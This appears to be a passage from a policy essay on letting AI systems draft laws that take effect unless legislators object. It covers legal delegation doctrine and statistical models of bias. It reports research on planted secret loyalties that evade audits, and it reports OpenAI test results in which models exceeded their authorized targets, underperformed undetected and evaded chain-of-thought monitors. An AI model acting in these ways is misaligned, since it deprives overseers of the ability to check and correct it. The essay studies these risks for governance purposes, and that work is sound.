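The developer's interests conflict most directly with the public's when the advice is about AI itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that leading companies could use a temporary advantage to shape national and international regulation and so make their power last. A developer would have little need to lobby if its system drafted the rules and those drafts became law unless someone objected. The legislature could bar the system from advising on AI, but the boundary would be hard to draw because electricity prices, copyright, export controls and air pollution limits near gas-fired data centres all affect an AI company's profits.

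Human experts also have conflicts of interest, but panel members can declare them, and 16 people with different employers are unlikely to be biased in the same direction on every question. A single model's bias would affect every recommendation, and if several governments used the model, the same bias would affect all of their recommendations.

Someone could also deliberately build a bias into an AI system. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that insiders might give AI systems secret loyalties, so that the systems would seem to work normally while advancing one person's or group's interests. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports experiments on small models in which tests from outside mostly missed a planted loyalty, but checks of the training data could reveal it. A government that can question a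 system but not inspect its training data therefore has limited protection.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger that citizens could lose influence without anyone seizing it. Governments and companies have served people partly because they depended on people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that dependence weakens as competition pushes them to replace people with AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

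The 60-day law could produce a small version of the problem even if AI stopped improving. Legislators who seldom reject a recommendation have little reason to pay for staff who could tell them when to reject one. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the legislature would keep its formal authority but lose some of its real authority each year, as it became less likely to learn the facts for itself.

### Private power under American law

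American courts limit how far the government may hand public power to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of their industry. The Court objected that these producers were private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the firms they bound. Four years later it upheld a law that let boards of coal companies only propose minimum prices, which an agency could approve, reject or change.

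The U.S. Supreme Court decided *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) on the same distinction. The case concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services. Each quarter a private non-profit company forecasts the fund's costs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the forecast to set what telecommunications companies must pay. The figure is "deemed approved" if the commission does not change it within 14 days. The challengers argued that this let a private company's forecast become law if the commission did nothing.

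The Court disagreed, six to three, because the commission had already reviewed the forecast and published the figure before the 14 days began. It held that a private recommendation is lawful if it cannot take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". How often the commission rejected a forecast did not matter legally, and the Court reasoned that a low rejection rate is ambiguous, since the two bodies might settle their differences before publication.

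The 60-day law would probably fail this test if a private developer ran the system, because no agency would have approved the recommendation when the 60 days began. Congress's silence could hardly count as approval, since Congress makes law by voting. The obvious fix is to have an official sign each recommendation before the 60 days begin. After *Braidwood*, that official would also have to be properly appointed and supervised. But the Court might accept a signature from an official who hadn't read the recommendation. The private delegation rule therefore guarantees an official the power to refuse a recommendation but doesn't ensure that anyone considers using it.

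A dispute over horse racing suggests that letting an AI system draft rules for an agency is legally safer than letting it investigate or punish people. In 2020 Congress let a private corporation write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the law down in 2022 because the corporation's rule-writing was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission. Thornton (2026), in *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions*, reports that in June 2026 the court again accepted the amended arrangements for writing rules but rejected those for enforcing them. Other appeals courts have disagreed, and the law firm FBT Gibbons (2026) expects the dispute to return to the Supreme Court.

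Coglianese and Lai see no insurmountable legal barrier to government use of AI, even where it replaces human judgment. They argue that courts object to delegating government power to private parties because those parties may serve themselves, whereas an algorithm optimizes for the objective its operators define. That objective must be mathematically precise, which in their view makes it more intelligible than most statutes. This argument works well for a program that predicts which factories are polluting, but less well for a general-purpose model, which is trained to produce answers that score well, an objective no legislature wrote. Coglianese and Lai also assume that operators act responsibly under active government oversight. Giving AI advice default force weakens that oversight because recommendations can take effect without anyone reading them.

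British law has a similar principle. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* explains that a person given a power by statute must exercise it themselves unless the law allows delegation, and that a court might treat a computer's decision as unlawful delegation. Parliament could remove that obstacle by passing the 60-day law.

### A bias that nobody has measured

Developers publish tests of how reliably their models behave, but good results do not show which way a model would lean on a policy question. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as its most aligned model, meaning roughly the one that best does what people intend. One test used difficult or impossible tasks to check whether models would exceed their instructions. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target in 48 per cent of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so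 in none.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The company looks for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working text it produces before an answer. Astra can control this text better and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When told to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected and sometimes got past monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it gave the model such instructions, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Tomek Korbak, who works at OpenAI, was more worried, writing in a post quoted by The Stack that this kind of monitoring "has no good substitute now".

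A model can therefore behave better on average while becoming harder to check. In Crawford and Sobel's setting, a leader who delegates to an expert with a known bias b loses b². If she does not know the bias, her average loss is

(average bias)² + (standard deviation of the bias)².

The standard deviation measures how far the bias typically lies from its average. Suppose a system's bias is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.2 too low. Its average bias is then 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the expected loss from delegation is 0.1² + 0.3², or 0.10. A leader who ignored the system and chose the middle policy would have an expected loss of 0.083.

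Nine-tenths of the loss comes from uncertainty about the bias. Removing the average bias would leave a loss of 0.09, still more than the loss from deciding uninformed. Tests that reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 would cut the loss to 0.02, even if the average bias stayed the same. The numbers are invented, because nobody has measured such a bias, but based on this example, a government should probably care at least as much about being able to check a model as about its average behaviour.

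An override helps if the legislature can tell when to use it. If the legislature recognized every case in which the system aimed 0.4 too high and chose the middle policy instead, its average loss would fall from 0.10 to about 0.06. A legislature that rejected recommendations at random would gain much less.

### Several developers, or a public one

Using advisers from several developers would stop one company from controlling the advice. Suppose three systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10 per cent of the time, and the government follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time.

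But developers train their models on much of the same text and often copy one another's methods. Suppose each system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and half of those errors come from a shared flaw that misleads all three at once. The shared flaw then causes errors in 5 per cent of cases, and each system errs independently in about 5.3 per cent of the rest. The majority is wrong about 5.8 per cent of the time, twice as often as it would be if all errors were independent. Adding more systems with the same flaw would not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

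Agreement among the systems would also be less reassuring than it seemed. Three systems that agree are wrong about once in 730 cases if their errors are independent, but about once in 17 with the shared flaw. A legislature would be least likely to question a unanimous recommendation, so shared errors would usually become law. Developers also share an interest in light regulation of AI, and outvoting one of them would not counter that interest.

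If the government trained and ran its own model, it would not depend on a company that had a commercial interest and could withdraw the service. But ministers would control the model's instructions and updates. Kennedy had to dismiss 17 people in public to change the vaccine committee, whereas a minister could change a government-run model by editing a file. An independent agency could run the model instead, but control of the advice would then depend on who made the agency's appointments and funded it. If the government adapted a private company's model to save money, the adapted model would inherit whatever biases the company had trained into the original.

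### Fixed versions, expiry dates and easier overrides

A law could require the developer to publish the system's standing instructions, so that outsiders could see whether anyone had told it to favour industry. They still could not see what it had learned in training. The policy-rule bills called for the Federal Reserve to provide a formula short enough to check by hand, and nothing comparable exists for a large model. Publication would also help lobbyists tailor their submissions to the instructions.

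The law could also freeze the model, so that one tested version gave all the advice until the legislature accepted another. This would prevent unannounced updates and let auditors keep learning about the same system. But the model's information would become more outdated each month, and any flaw discovered in it would remain until the legislature acted. Officials could supply recent studies with each question, which would give influence to whoever selected them. An exception for urgent security repairs would be sensible, though the developer would probably decide what was urgent.

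If the whole arrangement expired after three years, supporters would have to win a new vote to keep it. Congress has kept control of base closures in this way. An expiry date offers less protection once a government depends on the system. A government without its own analysts might renew a poor arrangement on the developer's terms because it had no other way to do the work. The law could reduce this risk by funding a small human staff throughout to test the system's recommendations.

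Easier overrides would help with recommendations that somebody has noticed. For example, if a fifth of the legislature objected to a recommendation, the law could suspend it until a majority voted for it, while uncontested recommendations would still pass by default. The twelve senators who stopped the veterans' commission show how a minority could abuse such a rule, but here the majority could end the delay by voting. Harmful details that no legislator spotted would still become law.

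A weakness of comply or explain is that the minister can approve advice without thinking. Studies of human oversight give little reason to expect officials to reliably catch a system's errors. But the minister has to make a decision that voters and courts can attribute to her, and she can keep the old limit by giving reasons, without assembling a majority.

### Reasons written by machines

Both versions of the law depend on written reasons, and an AI system can write persuasive reasons for almost any recommendation. Its explanation is more output, and does not necessarily describe what produced the advice. Courts learned from staff emails that Wilbur Ross's stated reason for the census question was false. The nearest equivalent for a model is its chain of thought, which OpenAI says has become less informative. Caputo hoped that reading chains of thought and studying models' internal workings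 might provide better assurance than human agencies can give. That may still prove right, but Astra's results are a setback.

A minister could also have an AI system write her reasons for accepting or refusing advice. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a Nevada plan to let AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals, cutting the time for each from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review and sign every ruling. If a busy referee overlooked a fact the AI had invented, the claimant might have no remedy, because a reviewing court could not substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

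Pasquale would require officials to think about a case themselves, and cites an Australian decision, *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), in support. A minister who had to consider submissions about land that Aboriginal women held sacred had relied on a summary. The judges ruled that he had to consider the submissions' actual contents, because a summary gave him only someone else's view of them. Under such a rule, a minister could not adopt an AI system's recommendation after reading only the system's account of the evidence. Pasquale notes that American courts put more emphasis on the explanation for a decision than on whether the official considered the matter, and concedes that such consideration is hard to prove afterwards.

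Outsiders can test an AI system's stated reasons by putting the same question to it hundreds of times with a single detail changed, which is impossible with a human panel. For example, the system might cite medical evidence for recommending a looser ozone limit, but recommend a stricter one when the main beneficiary is no longer its developer's largest customer. Its stated reason would then be at best incomplete. Such tests could miss a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances. They also require outsiders to be able to run the exact version that advised the government, much as Eisai needed a working copy of NICE's model.
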